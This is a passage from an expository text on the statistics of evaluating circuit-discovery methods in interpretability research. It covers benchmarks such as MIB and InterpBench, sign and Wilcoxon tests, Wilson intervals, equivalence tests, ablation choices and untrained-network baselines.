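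Testing on the private set protects against fitting a method to particular prompts. For IOI, it also protects against fitting to particular wording, because Mueller and colleagues divided the sentence templates, names, objects and places into four groups with no overlap. A circuit that worked only for certain names would do badly on the private set. The protection is weaker for the colour questions because the validation and private sets are both small. If a circuit agrees with the network on 80% of 50 prompts, the 95% margin of error is about 11 percentage points. Researchers could easily pick a setting that did well on the validation prompts only by chance, and the private set would be only a rough check on this.

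For a private test set to help, every method in a comparison must also be scored on it. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. Its results tables label the scores as private-test scores, but those for the older methods match the public-test scores in Mueller and colleagues' paper. On one of MIB's measures for IOI in GPT-2 Small, the best submission scored 2.43. Exact patching of every edge scored 2.30 on the public prompts and 2.39 on the private ones, so the submission's lead shrinks from 0.13 to 0.04 when both are scored on private prompts.

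The larger gap in MIB's protection is that all four sets contain the same tasks and models. One team in the competition tried four ways of merging the scores of several methods (the mean, a weighted average, the maximum and the minimum) and kept the mean because it worked best. The mean can be scored fairly on private prompts for these tasks, but that score can't show whether it would be the best choice for a new task, because the private IOI prompts test the same behaviour in the same network as the public ones. A method that researchers have refined on IOI for years would likewise keep its advantage on the private set.

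Mueller and colleagues partly addressed this by including the colour questions and ARC, which they chose because interpretability researchers had not studied them. That advantage fades as more teams develop methods on the benchmark.

Only one network in MIB has a known circuit. Mueller and colleagues trained it in the style of InterpBench, and its task is again a simplified version of IOI. Arad and colleagues report no score on it for any submitted method. The private scores are therefore evidence that the submitted circuits work on new prompts, but not that the methods find the right components.

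Researchers can learn more from MIB by holding out whole tasks. They could choose all their settings on IOI, arithmetic and the colour questions, then run the method once on ARC. Because the colour questions and ARC are both multiple-choice, a stricter test would hold out both.

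## Comparing methods on a handful of circuits

After fixing every method's settings, researchers can compare the methods to see which is better. The sample size for this comparison is the number of known circuits, which was three for Syed and colleagues, five for Conmy and colleagues and 16 for Gupta and colleagues. Samples this small can support some conclusions, but fewer than the published comparisons draw.

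### Why thousands of edges are not thousands of tests

A network with 32,000 edges provides fewer than 32,000 independent tests of a method, because the edges are not independent. The IOI reference circuit that Conmy and colleagues used has 1,041 edges, and each of its components touches around 50 of them. If a method gets one head wrong, it can therefore misplace dozens of edges at once.

Even a perfect measurement on one circuit is weak evidence about which method will do better on another. Suppose two methods are equally good on average, but the difference between their AUROC scores has a standard deviation of 0.10 from circuit to circuit. A researcher compares them on a single circuit and treats its edges as independent, which gives the difference a standard error of 0.01. Any difference above 0.02 then looks statistically significant, and the methods will differ by at least that much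 on about 85% of circuits. The researcher will usually conclude that one method is better, even though the other could easily score higher on a different circuit. Adding edges or prompts shrinks the standard error and makes this mistake more likely.

### What five circuits can show

The simplest test that treats each circuit as one observation is the sign test, which counts how many circuits each method wins. If two methods are equally good, each circuit is like a coin toss. The probability that one method wins all five circuits is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625, with the factor of 2 included because either method could be the winner. This is above the usual significance threshold of 0.05, so even winning all five circuits is not statistically significant.

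| Circuits | Wins needed for p < 0.05 | p-value with that many wins |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | not possible | 0.0625 with five wins |
| 6 | 6 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.021 |
| 16 | 13 | 0.021 |
| 20 | 15 | 0.041 |

In the main setting of the 2023 ACDC test by Conmy and colleagues, ACDC had a higher edge AUROC than Subnetwork Probing on all five circuits. The leads were 0.045 on Docstring, 0.047 on Greater-Than, 0.046 on IOI, and 0.154 and 0.007 on the two Tracr circuits. A one-sided test would halve the p-value from 0.0625 to 0.031, but it is legitimate only if the researchers had decided beforehand to ignore a lead for the other method. A paired t-test, which also uses the sizes of the leads, gives about 0.07, but it assumes that the differences are normally distributed, and five values are too few to check that.

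The five circuits are also not fully independent, since two come from GPT-2 Small and two from the same compiler. ACDC won on all five with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but on only three when Conmy and colleagues used each task's own metric instead. They described the overall results as mixed, which is fair.

Success rates are just as uncertain. If a method recovers two circuits out of three, its observed success rate is 67%. The textbook 95% interval, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, runs from 13% to 120%, so it is useless here. The Wilson interval stays between 0% and 100%. For an observed rate p̂ on n circuits and z = 1.96, its ends are

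( p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / (1 + z²/n)

| Circuits recovered | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 67% | 21% to 94% |
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 38% to 96% |
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 57% to 100% |
| 40 of 50 | 80% | 67% to 89% |

Two successes in three are compatible with a method that fails on most circuits and with one that almost never fails.

### Five methods on 16 planted circuits

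InterpBench's planted circuits made a larger comparison possible. Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and two versions of Subnetwork Probing (SP) on 16 networks. Node SP learns a mask over components, and edge SP learns one over edges. For each pair of methods, they reported a p-value and an effect size. The effect size is the probability that the first method's AUROC on a randomly chosen network is higher than the second method's on a separate random draw. Ties count as half, so a value of 0.5 means no difference.

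Their clearest result was that ACDC beats node SP, with a p-value of about 0.0004 and an effect size of 0.742. By contrast, they say SP was about as good as ACDC on the earlier five circuits. ACDC had in fact won on all five in the main setting, but five wins were too few to establish that it was the better method.

The appendix names the test as the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney U test, which treats the two sets of scores as if they came from unrelated networks. The reported effect size and p-value are inconsistent under that test. With 16 scores on each side there are 256 possible pairings, and an effect size of 0.742 means that ACDC has the better score in about 190 of them. Chance alone would give an average of 128, with a standard deviation of 26.5. ACDC's total is 2.3 standard deviations above that, which gives a p-value of about 0.02, nearly 50 times the reported one.

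A paired test can produce 0.0004. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test works as follows:

1. Subtract one method's score from the other's on each network.
2. Rank the 16 differences by size, ignoring their signs.
3. Add up the ranks of the networks where the first method lost.
4. Count how many of the 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible patterns of wins and losses would give a total at least as extreme.

The reported p-value, 0.000427, equals 28/65,536 to the last reported digit, and four of the other nine p-values are also exact fractions of this kind. Gupta and colleagues therefore almost certainly ran the paired test and mislabelled it. A p-value of 28/65,536 also means that the ranks of ACDC's losses add up to 6, so node SP beat ACDC on at most three networks, and never by more than the sixth-smallest difference.

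The table compares the reported p-values with those an unpaired test would give for the same effect sizes.

| ACDC compared with | Effect size | Reported p-value | Unpaired p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node SP | 0.742 | 0.0004 | 0.02 |
| Edge SP | 0.541 | 0.028 | 0.7 |
| EAP | 0.910 | 0.00006 | 0.00008 |
| EAP-IG | 0.555 | 0.099 | 0.6 |

The paired test is appropriate because every method ran on the same networks, and some networks are harder than others. If one method always scores 0.01 above another while scores range from 0.6 to 1.0 across networks, an unpaired test will miss the difference. The effect size will miss it for the same reason, so it is a poor supplement to a paired test. The median of the per-network differences would be more informative.

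ACDC's lead over edge SP is also weaker than it looks because it is not significant after correction for multiple tests. Comparing five methods in pairs takes ten tests, so the probability that at least one is significant by luck is well above 5%. Holm's correction compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on until one exceeds its threshold. Six of the ten differences remain significant, including ACDC's leads over node SP and EAP.

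The measure of error also varied between methods. On tasks with categorical answers, ACDC and both versions of SP used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, while EAP and EAP-IG used cross-entropy. Node SP was also at a disadvantage because Gupta and colleagues counted it as returning every edge between two components it selected. That conversion may explain part of ACDC's advantage over node SP, and the effect size is much smaller against edge SP, which does not need it.

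### "Not significantly different" does not mean "as good as"

Gupta and colleagues found no significant difference between ACDC and EAP-IG, and concluded that EAP-IG "is as good as ACDC for the tasks in the benchmark". This does not follow, because a high p-value can also mean that the test had too few networks to separate the two methods. By their own effect size, ACDC is slightly further ahead of EAP-IG than of edge SP, which they call significantly worse than ACDC.

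To show that two methods are about equally good, researchers need an equivalence test. Before seeing the results, they choose a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. They then test two hypotheses, that the first method is better by more than the margin and that it is worse by more than the margin. If they reject both at the 5% level, the methods are equivalent within that margin. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the average difference lies entirely inside the margin.

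Suppose one method leads another by an average of 0.03 AUROC over 16 networks, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.07 between networks (invented figures). The standard error is 0.07/√16, or 0.0175. A paired t-test gives a p-value of about 0.11, so the difference is not significant. The 90% interval runs from −0.001 to 0.061. This doesn't establish equivalence within a margin of 0.02 either, because the interval includes differences three times that size. Sixteen networks are therefore too few to decide whether the methods differ or are equivalent.

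Showing that two methods are equivalent often takes more data than showing that they differ. If the two methods were truly equal and the standard deviation were still 0.07, researchers would need more than 100 networks for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within 0.02, and InterpBench has 86. With a margin of 0.05, they would need about 19.

### How MIB scores a method

Planted circuits are small, so researchers also want to compare methods on language models whose circuits nobody knows for certain. The circuit track of MIB does this with two scores based on faithfulness f (0 for the fully ablated network, 1 for the intact one). Mueller and colleagues measure f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and summarise the resulting curve. If C_k is the circuit with a share k of the edges, then

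CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. Mueller and colleagues join the ten points with straight lines to calculate the areas. Four invented curves show how the scores behave:

| Faithfulness of the method's circuits | CPR | CMD |
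|---|---|---|
| 0 at every size below 100%, then 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0 up to 5% of the edges, 1 from 10% | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| 1 at every size | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 up to 50% of the edges, then 1 | 1.75 | 0.75 |

The scores in the first row nearly match those of random circuits in MIB. The last row has an excellent CPR but a CMD as bad as a random circuit's, because its circuits do the task twice as well as the full network. CPR therefore rewards including the parts that help with a task, whereas CMD rewards matching the network's behaviour.

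The second and third rows show a weakness of both scores. In GPT-2 Small, 0.1% of the edges is about 32 and 10% is about 3,250. A method that needs 3,250 edges to match the network scores only 0.07 worse than one that needs 32, because sizes from 50% to 100% make up half of the range. Yet a researcher might be able to understand a circuit of 32 edges, but probably not one of 3,250. Papers that use these scores should also report faithfulness at small sizes.

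MIB also includes one recovery score, the AUROC over edges on a single trained network with a known IOI circuit. Random scores got 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5, so either luck or how the curve is traced can change this score by 0.06. Seven methods scored between 0.71 and 0.81, too close together to rank using one network.

The recovery score does not agree well with CMD. Exact patching of every edge had the best CMD for IOI in GPT-2 Small, 0.02, but its AUROC on the known circuit was only 0.28, worse than random. EAP with mean ablation had the second-highest AUROC, 0.78, but a CMD of 0.29. Across ten methods, the rank correlation between the two scores is about zero, or about 0.35 if exact patching is excluded. Mueller and colleagues ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, which may partly explain its low AUROC. The two scores also come from different networks, so the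 disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong, but it does make a good CMD weak evidence that a method would recover a known circuit.

When MIB is used to compare methods, the sample is the 11 combinations of model and task in its results tables. These cover four models and four kinds of task, and five of them use Llama-3.1. MIB's datasets range from 260 colour questions to about 75,000 arithmetic problems, but having more prompts doesn't make this sample larger.

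### Do the rankings agree?

The three teams in the 2025 BlackboxNLP competition took different approaches to MIB's circuit track. One team combined existing methods in three ways. Its parallel ensemble averages the edge scores of EAP and two versions of EAP-IG. Its sequential ensemble trains a mask starting from EAP-IG's scores, and its hybrid ensemble averages all four sets of scores. Nikankin and colleagues changed how edges are selected after scoring, partly with the sign filter described earlier. The third team scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges.

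The table gives CPR for the three combinations that all the teams covered, from the results that Arad and colleagues published.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 Small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Colour questions, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |
| Sequential ensemble | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 |
| Parallel ensemble | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 |
| Path scoring | 2.24 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Edge selection | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 |
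| EAP-IG | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| Exact patching | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |

The hybrid ensemble ranks first or ties for first each time, but three combinations from two models are limited evidence for recommending it. Path scoring does well in GPT-2 Small, but on the same task in Qwen-2.5 it barely beats random circuits, which score 0.28. Tests on GPT-2 Small alone would not have shown this difference.

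Nikankin and colleagues covered nine of the 11 combinations, enough for a sign test against EAP-IG. On CPR, their method won seven and lost two (p = 0.18). On CMD, it won three, lost three and tied three at the two decimals reported. Its average CMD over the nine was 0.08, worse than EAP-IG's 0.05, and most of the gap came from a score of 0.45 on the colour questions in Llama-3.1. Arad and colleagues call the method's CMD scores especially strong, but they also write that there is "no clear winner", which describes these results better.

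The ranking of methods can reverse even between closely related tasks. On the colour questions in Llama-3.1, NAP-IG, which applies integrated gradients to whole components, has a CPR of 1.87, compared with 1.05 for EAP-IG. In the same model, on the easier ARC science questions, which are also multiple-choice, NAP-IG scores 0.26, the same as random circuits.

The MIB leaderboard stayed open after the competition, and researchers still use the benchmark to test newer methods. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) introduced GIM, a method that corrects an error in how gradients pass through attention. Suppose a head attends equally to two positions that hold the same information. Suppressing one changes nothing because the head shifts its attention to the other, so the gradient for each is close to zero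 even though the head needs at least one of them. GIM changes the gradient calculation to approximate the effect of suppressing both together, and makes two similar corrections elsewhere in the network.

GIM beat EAP-IG on CPR in all 11 combinations, averaging 2.13 against 1.56. If the 11 results are treated as independent, the p-value is 0.001. Averaging them by model, or by kind of task, leaves four wins out of four and a p-value of 0.125. The strength of the evidence is somewhere between what these two p-values suggest. The lead is large and consistent enough to take seriously, but testing two more models would strengthen the evidence more than adding thousands of prompts.

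On CMD, GIM did better on three combinations, worse on four and the same on four, and both methods averaged 0.07. Edin and colleagues argue that CMD is flawed because it selects edges by the absolute size of their scores. A method that correctly finds harmful components will include them early, and its circuits will then perform worse than the network. This objection is reasonable for small circuits, but the harmful components are part of the network too, and a score that ignored them would suit only researchers who want the helpful part of the mechanism. GIM's results support a claim about finding helpful components, and Edin and colleagues report no score for GIM on MIB's known circuit.

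None of these MIB tables gives error bars, but two of them happen to include the same methods, which gives some idea of how much the scores can vary. For IOI in GPT-2 Small, the hybrid ensemble has a CPR of 2.43 in the competition results, which are labelled private-test, and 2.23 in the table by Edin and colleagues, who used the public test set. Exact patching scored 2.30 in both tables, so it is behind the ensemble in the first and ahead of it in the second. GIM's 2.24 on this task is too close to the ensemble's 2.23 to rank one above the other.

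### A better analysis

The following steps need little beyond the scores that most evaluations already produce.

1. **Publish the difference on every circuit.** Readers can then see whether a lead is consistent or comes from one case. Circuits from the same network should appear together, and if they behave alike, researchers should average them before testing.

2. **Use a paired test.** The signed-rank test suits most comparisons. With fewer than six independent circuits, neither it nor the sign test can reach 0.05, so researchers should show the differences and leave out the verdict. With several methods, they should apply Holm's correction. If the claim is that two methods are equally good, they should run an equivalence test.

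3. **Resample circuits to get an interval.** Draw circuits at random with repeats, keep both methods' scores for each circuit together, and recompute the average difference a few thousand times. Resampling only prompts or edges would give the uncertainty for these particular circuits. This method is too optimistic with very few circuits. On ACDC's five leads over SP it gives an interval of about 0.02 to 0.11, which excludes zero only because no resample can contain a loss when the data have none. The interval from the t-test, −0.01 to 0.13, is more honest.

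4. **Estimate how many circuits the comparison needs.** Let s be the standard deviation of the differences between circuits and Δ the smallest average difference worth detecting. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the number is roughly

n = 7.85 × (s/Δ)² + 2

If the difference between two methods' scores has a standard deviation s of 0.10 across circuits, researchers need 34 circuits for an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.05, and 198 to detect 0.02. An estimate of s from five pilot circuits is very rough, and the true value could be nearly three times as large. If researchers count only which method wins on each circuit, they need 20 circuits for an 80% chance of detecting a method that is better on 80% of all circuits.

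InterpBench has enough networks for the 34-circuit comparison, with 52 left over for tuning. Researchers can also plant new circuits themselves. Gupta and colleagues usually needed one to eight hours on a single graphics card to train each network, so training 34 new ones would take about 11 days at most.

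## Judging a circuit when no ground truth exists

Planted circuits make it easier to compare methods, but the networks that researchers most want to understand have no known circuits. For these networks, researchers usually judge a proposed circuit by its faithfulness or by comparing it with chance. They can test how reliable these checks are on cases where they have independent evidence about which circuit is better.

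### Does the better circuit get the higher score?

Geng and colleagues did this with pairs of circuits of equal size. They used ten InterpBench networks and four tasks in ordinarily trained networks: IOI, Greater-Than, Docstring and Acronym, in which GPT-2 Small predicts the letters of an acronym. They measured two things for each circuit:

- **Faithfulness**, on 100 prompts, is how close the circuit's output probabilities are to the network's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They measured it separately with resampling, mean ablation and zero ablation.
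- **Held-out agreement**, on 100 other prompts, is how often the circuit gives the same answer as the network. This measure always uses resampling. For Greater-Than, it counts valid answers instead.

They call a pair misranked when the circuit with the higher faithfulness has the lower held-out agreement.

The first experiment replaced parts of each reference circuit, from a single part up to 75% of the circuit, with random parts from outside it. For the four ordinary tasks, this produced 630 altered circuits and 50,535 pairs.

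| Ablation used for faithfulness | Pairs misranked | Median loss in agreement | Reversals that lose at least 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 2,879 (5.7%) | 1.0 point | 333 |
| Mean | 7,824 (15.5%) | 3.0 points | 2,968 |
| Zero | 16,234 (32.1%) | 14.1 points | 10,607 |

The second experiment used circuits found by search methods. Geng and colleagues ran four methods 30 times per task, with 100 search prompts each time, and cut every result to the size of the reference circuit. They then compared circuits from the same method and task. The table shows the results for the four ordinary tasks under resampling.

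| Method | Pairs misranked | Average loss when misranked |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points |
| Edge SP | 13.2% | 2.0 points |

Changing the metric made little difference. Across all four methods, the misranking rate was 18.0% with the divergence, 16.4% with the logit difference and 17.6% with the probability difference.

### How much of this is noise?

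A 24% rate of wrong orderings is less serious than it sounds, because repeated runs of one method tend to find circuits that are about equally good. EAP-IG's circuits for IOI, for example, had an average agreement of 98.1%. If two circuits are exactly equal, any score will put them in the "wrong" order half the time, so the size of the loss from a wrong ordering matters more than how often it happens.

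Most of the losses under resampling are tiny. Each of the 100 held-out prompts was run with three different replacement prompts, so a task with one answer per prompt has 300 answers. The median loss was 0.67 points, or two answers out of 300, among the misranked pairs from search methods, and one point, or about one prompt in 100, among the altered circuits. A one-point gap could arise if one circuit is right on two prompts that the other gets wrong and wrong on one that the other gets right, so another 100 prompts could easily reverse the order.

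The 333 reversals that lose at least five points, which are 12% of the reversals and 0.7% of all pairs, are harder to dismiss. But even if one circuit wins on five prompts and the other on none, a sign test gives a p-value of 0.0625. Geng and colleagues describe a bootstrap that resamples the prompts 10,000 times, but their tables give no intervals, and they count misrankings without requiring a minimum gap. A third set of prompts would have shown how many of the large losses persist.

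The pairs are also far from independent. The 16,110 IOI pairs come from 180 altered circuits, so one unusual circuit can affect 179 pairs. All 180 are variants of one reference circuit in one network. Geng and colleagues acknowledge this and treat their counts as descriptions of these particular circuits. For a general claim about faithfulness, the effective sample size is closer to 14, the number of tasks, than to the tens of thousands of pairs.

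Some of the reversals arise because the two measures assess different things, not because of noise, so they aren't clearly mistakes. Suppose the network gives "Mary" a probability of 52% and "John" 48%. Circuit A gives 48% and 52%, while circuit B gives 99% and 1%. Circuit A is much closer to the network, with a divergence of 0.003 compared with 1.52 for B, but only B gives the same answer as the network. If this pattern were common, A would have higher faithfulness and B higher agreement, and the pair would count as misranked even though many researchers would consider A the better description of the network.

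Held-out agreement measures behaviour under ablation, so it can't show which circuit the network really uses. On all ten InterpBench networks, EAP-IG's circuits had an average agreement at least as high as the known reference circuit's, so agreement alone could not have identified the reference. On one network, they averaged 100% and the reference 97.8%. Each network had at least 25 distinct EAP-IG circuits, at most one of which could be identical to the reference. The others may still contain the right components, because the converted reference keeps every outgoing edge of each component, including edges the network may not need.

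### The ablation matters more than the metric

The choice of ablation method has too large an effect to be noise. Measuring faithfulness with zero ablation instead of resampling raised the misranking rate from 5.7% to 32.1%, using the same altered circuits and held-out measure. For Greater-Than, the rate reached 53.4%, which is worse than chance, with an average loss of 25.5 points.

In the most extreme result, faithfulness under zero ablation misranked 139 of 180 comparisons (77%) between an InterpBench network's known circuit and an altered one. The average loss was only 5.4 points, because this task barely distinguishes good circuits from bad ones. On another network the rate was 72%, but the average loss was 61 points. When Geng and colleagues replaced 75% of that network's known circuit, agreement fell from 99.9% to an average of 10.8%, but faithfulness under zero ablation still scored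 the altered circuit higher in all 30 comparisons.

These failures probably happen because zero ablation also removes the constant amounts that components outside an InterpBench circuit can add to the output. Without these constants, the known circuit can perform badly, and an altered circuit that includes some of the outside components may do better. The 77% figure is therefore mainly evidence against using zero ablation to judge these networks.

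Under resampling, only 50 of 1,769 comparisons with the known InterpBench circuits (2.8%) were misranked, and none of them lost as much as five points. This is reassuring, but the test favors resampling because InterpBench was trained with it and held-out agreement is measured with it. GPT-2 Small was not trained to keep its circuits intact under resampling, so the result may not hold there.

When the right ablation is unknown, researchers should compare candidate circuits under more than one. If the ranking depends on the ablation, they should report the results for each ablation instead of calling one circuit the best. They should treat two circuits as tied if the interval for the difference between their scores includes zero.

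### Can restoring signals correct the ranking?

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to what they call context distortion. Ablation changes the inputs to the components that remain in the circuit, so a circuit might score well because it works with the replacement signals, even if it doesn't match the network's normal computation.

To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs from the search methods' circuits. Each pair had a gap in agreement of at least 0.5 points, and the faithfulness ranking had to be wrong on both sets of prompts. They then restored some of the network's original signals:

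1. Group the ablated connections by the component that receives them.
2. Pick a random 80% of the groups and restore their original signals in both circuits.
3. Check whether the circuit with the higher original agreement now has the higher faithfulness. Try up to ten random selections.
4. Repeat with 40%, 20%, 10% and 5% of the groups, drawing from a selection that worked at the previous level if there was one.
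5. Count the pair as corrected if the same selection also works on the held-out prompts.

This corrected 96 of the 100 pairs. At the 80% level it corrected 92, but restoring that much makes both circuits almost identical to the full network, so a small remaining difference can decide their order. The 60 corrections at the 5% level are more interesting because, in a typical case, restoring 17 connections into a single component was enough.

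The experiment shows that the rankings depend on the surrounding signals, but it doesn't show that the original signals are especially likely to correct them, because each pair had up to 50 attempts. If a random change in the signals reversed a ranking 10% of the time, independently on each attempt, at least one of 50 attempts would succeed 99.5% of the time. The check on held-out prompts rules out corrections that work only on the search prompts, but the rankings could still be easy to reverse.

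Geng and colleagues say they ran no matched random controls. A useful control would be to run the same search on 100 correctly ranked pairs and count how often it makes the ranking wrong. If that happened in 90 cases, the 96 corrections would mean only that the rankings are easy to change.

### Testing a circuit against explicit hypotheses

Comparing two candidate circuits doesn't show whether either is good enough. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) proposed five statistical tests for a single circuit. Each test has a null hypothesis, which researchers assume is true until the data contradict it.

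| Test | Null hypothesis | Conclusion if the data reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outperforms the network on 40% to 60% of inputs | The circuit and the network perform differently |
| Independence | With the circuit removed, the rest of the network's score is unrelated to the full network's score | Some relevant information lies outside the circuit |
| Minimality | Removing a given edge has a larger effect than removing a randomly added edge more than 90% of the time | The edge is unnecessary |
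| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than a random circuit at most 90% of the time | The circuit is better than nearly all random ones |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random circuit at most 90% of the time | The circuit matters more than nearly all random ones |

The minimality test needs examples of edges that don't matter. Shi and colleagues create them by adding a random path to the circuit. They then remove one of the added edges and measure how much the score changes. They repeat this 1,000 or 10,000 times, depending on the task, to get a distribution for comparison. Because the test covers many edges, they divide the significance threshold by the number of edges.

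They applied the tests to six circuits. Two were compiled with Tracr and fitted the ideal properties well. The other four were IOI, Greater-Than, Docstring and an induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence, such as completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". IOI and Greater-Than failed all three strict tests (equivalence, independence and minimality), Docstring passed only minimality, and the induction circuit passed independence and minimality.

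Neither circuit was minimal. Removing about half of the Greater-Than circuit's edges left its faithfulness unchanged, and removing about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges had little effect. This is also a problem for evaluations that use these circuits as ground truth, because a method that left out the unnecessary half of the Greater-Than edges would have a recall of only about 50%.

A pass is harder to interpret. A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when they do not reject the null hypothesis, which is more likely with fewer prompts. Suppose a circuit outperforms the network on 70% of all inputs. It would pass the equivalence test about 89% of the time with 20 prompts, but only about 10% of the time with 200. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their tests miss real differences.

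The equivalence test also ignores the size of the differences. A circuit can pass even if it does much better than the network on half the prompts and much worse on the rest, while a circuit that is always worse by a trivial amount fails. Researchers should therefore also look at the typical difference on individual prompts.

### Comparing a circuit with random circuits

The sufficiency test compares a candidate circuit's faithfulness score with the scores of random circuits. Shi and colleagues build each random circuit by adding random paths from the input to the output until it reaches a chosen size. They draw 100 of these circuits and reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level only if the candidate is more faithful than at least 96 of them.

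All four circuits found by hand did much better than random ones. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits beat random circuits containing 90% of the network's edges, while the Docstring and induction circuits beat random circuits containing 30%. The published circuits are therefore very unlikely to be arbitrary selections.

A large candidate circuit can more easily beat random circuits with 90% of the edges, because nearly all of them will be missing part of the candidate. If a random circuit keeps each edge with a probability of 90%, it has an 8% chance of containing all 24 edges of the Docstring circuit, but almost no chance of containing all 963 edges in this version of the IOI circuit. Shi and colleagues therefore also plot how often a random circuit contains the candidate. If the network used only the candidate, a random circuit should match the candidate's faithfulness about that often. The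 induction circuit fitted this expectation better than the Docstring circuit did.

Random circuits of the same size are an even weaker baseline for large networks, because they rarely connect the right components. A harder baseline keeps most of the candidate circuit and replaces the rest at random. Geng and colleagues' altered circuits can serve as this harder baseline. The table shows the average held-out agreement of these circuits.

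| Circuit | Unaltered | 5% replaced | 20% replaced | 75% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 99.0% | 94.7% | 66.2% | 47.7% |
| Greater-Than | 99.7% | 95.7% | 78.5% | 53.7% |
| InterpBench network 93 | 99.9% | 85.7% | 46.5% | 10.8% |
| InterpBench network 111 | 97.3% | 95.1% | 92.5% | 90.2% |

Interpreting an agreement score requires the baseline. An agreement of 90% would be strong evidence for a circuit in network 93 but almost no evidence in network 111, where a circuit still scores 90% after losing three-quarters of its edges.

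The comparison also shows that high agreement can support the selection of edges as a whole, but not the claim that a particular edge belongs to it. Replacing 48 of the IOI circuit's 963 edges lowers agreement noticeably, by about four points. Replacing one edge lowers it by an average of 0.04 points, which is far too little to detect with 100 prompts.

Damage from removing a circuit is less reliable evidence. In the partial necessity test, removing any of the four hand-found circuits did more damage than removing random circuits drawn from outside it. But when the random circuits could come from anywhere in the network, removing the hand-found circuit did not always do more damage. For IOI and Greater-Than, resampling the entire network did less damage than resampling only the circuit, though this did not happen with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage alone is not enough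 to judge a circuit.

### Running the same search on an untrained network

Random circuits test whether a particular selection is special within a trained network, but not whether the search would also return a convincing result from a network that had learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard analyses found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The paper recommends using the untrained-network baseline, described earlier for ranks, to calculate a p-value. Researchers repeat the whole analysis, including any tuning, on B networks with random weights. To get the p-value, they add 1 to the number of these networks that score at least as high as the trained one, then divide by B + 1.

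If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained network's score, the p-value is 4/101, or 0.04. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so 20 are just enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The paper demonstrates this on probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from a network's activations, rather than on circuits. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT predicted whether a film review was positive much better than guessing, but none of the layers differed significantly from 100 randomly initialised versions of the model. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only the middle layers differed significantly. Much of the information was already in the input words and survived the random layers, so anyone comparing the probes only with guessing would have attributed it to the trained layers.

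Comparing against an untrained network is harder for circuits, because faithfulness is the circuit's effect divided by the full network's effect, and an untrained network that can't do the task has an effect close to zero. Measuring the effect in logits avoids the division but makes the test too easy, because almost any circuit from a trained network will beat one from a network without the behaviour.

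Untrained networks are more useful for checking flexible searches. A method that trains a mask over thousands of edges might find a subset that performs the task even in a random network, because it has so many subsets to choose from. *Dead Salmons* cites earlier work that found many incompatible explanations in small networks, including random ones. If a mask-training method reaches 90% accuracy on random networks, the same accuracy on a trained network is weak evidence of what training produced.

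Researchers can also randomise less of the network. The paper suggests reinitialising a single block of layers or using a partly trained version of the same model. Keeping the trained word vectors and randomising everything else tests whether the later layers add anything. In a test of whether Pythia-160M encodes where places are, the word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in coordinates. Randomised layers lowered this to 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. Comparing the trained layers only with chance would therefore have been a poor test of what they had learned.

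### From small built networks to large models

A good score on planted circuits is sometimes the best evidence that a method works, but it is limited evidence that the method will work on a large model. Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as a "worst-case analysis", meaning that a method that cannot find accurate circuits there won't give faithful results in leading language models. In effect, they treat success on the benchmark as necessary but not sufficient. They also warn that the networks are very small and perform only one task each, so results may not carry over to larger models.

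Success on InterpBench doesn't guarantee that a method will work on a language model. A language model doesn't divide as cleanly into used and unused components as InterpBench's networks do, it may contain backup components, and it uses the same components for many tasks. A method could separate used from unused components very well and still perform poorly when most components contribute a little.

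A method with 90% precision on planted circuits may be correct about fewer than 90% of the edges it returns in a large model, because precision falls as true edges become rarer.

The claim that a method must succeed on planted circuits to work on larger models is more plausible, but it has exceptions. If EAP did poorly on InterpBench because the gradients in its networks are very small, EAP could still do better on an ordinary language model. Gupta and colleagues also left out sparse autoencoders, a tool for separating overlapping features, because InterpBench's networks have too few features for a meaningful test. A failure on planted circuits should count heavily against a method only if the cause of the failure is also likely to be present in the larger model.

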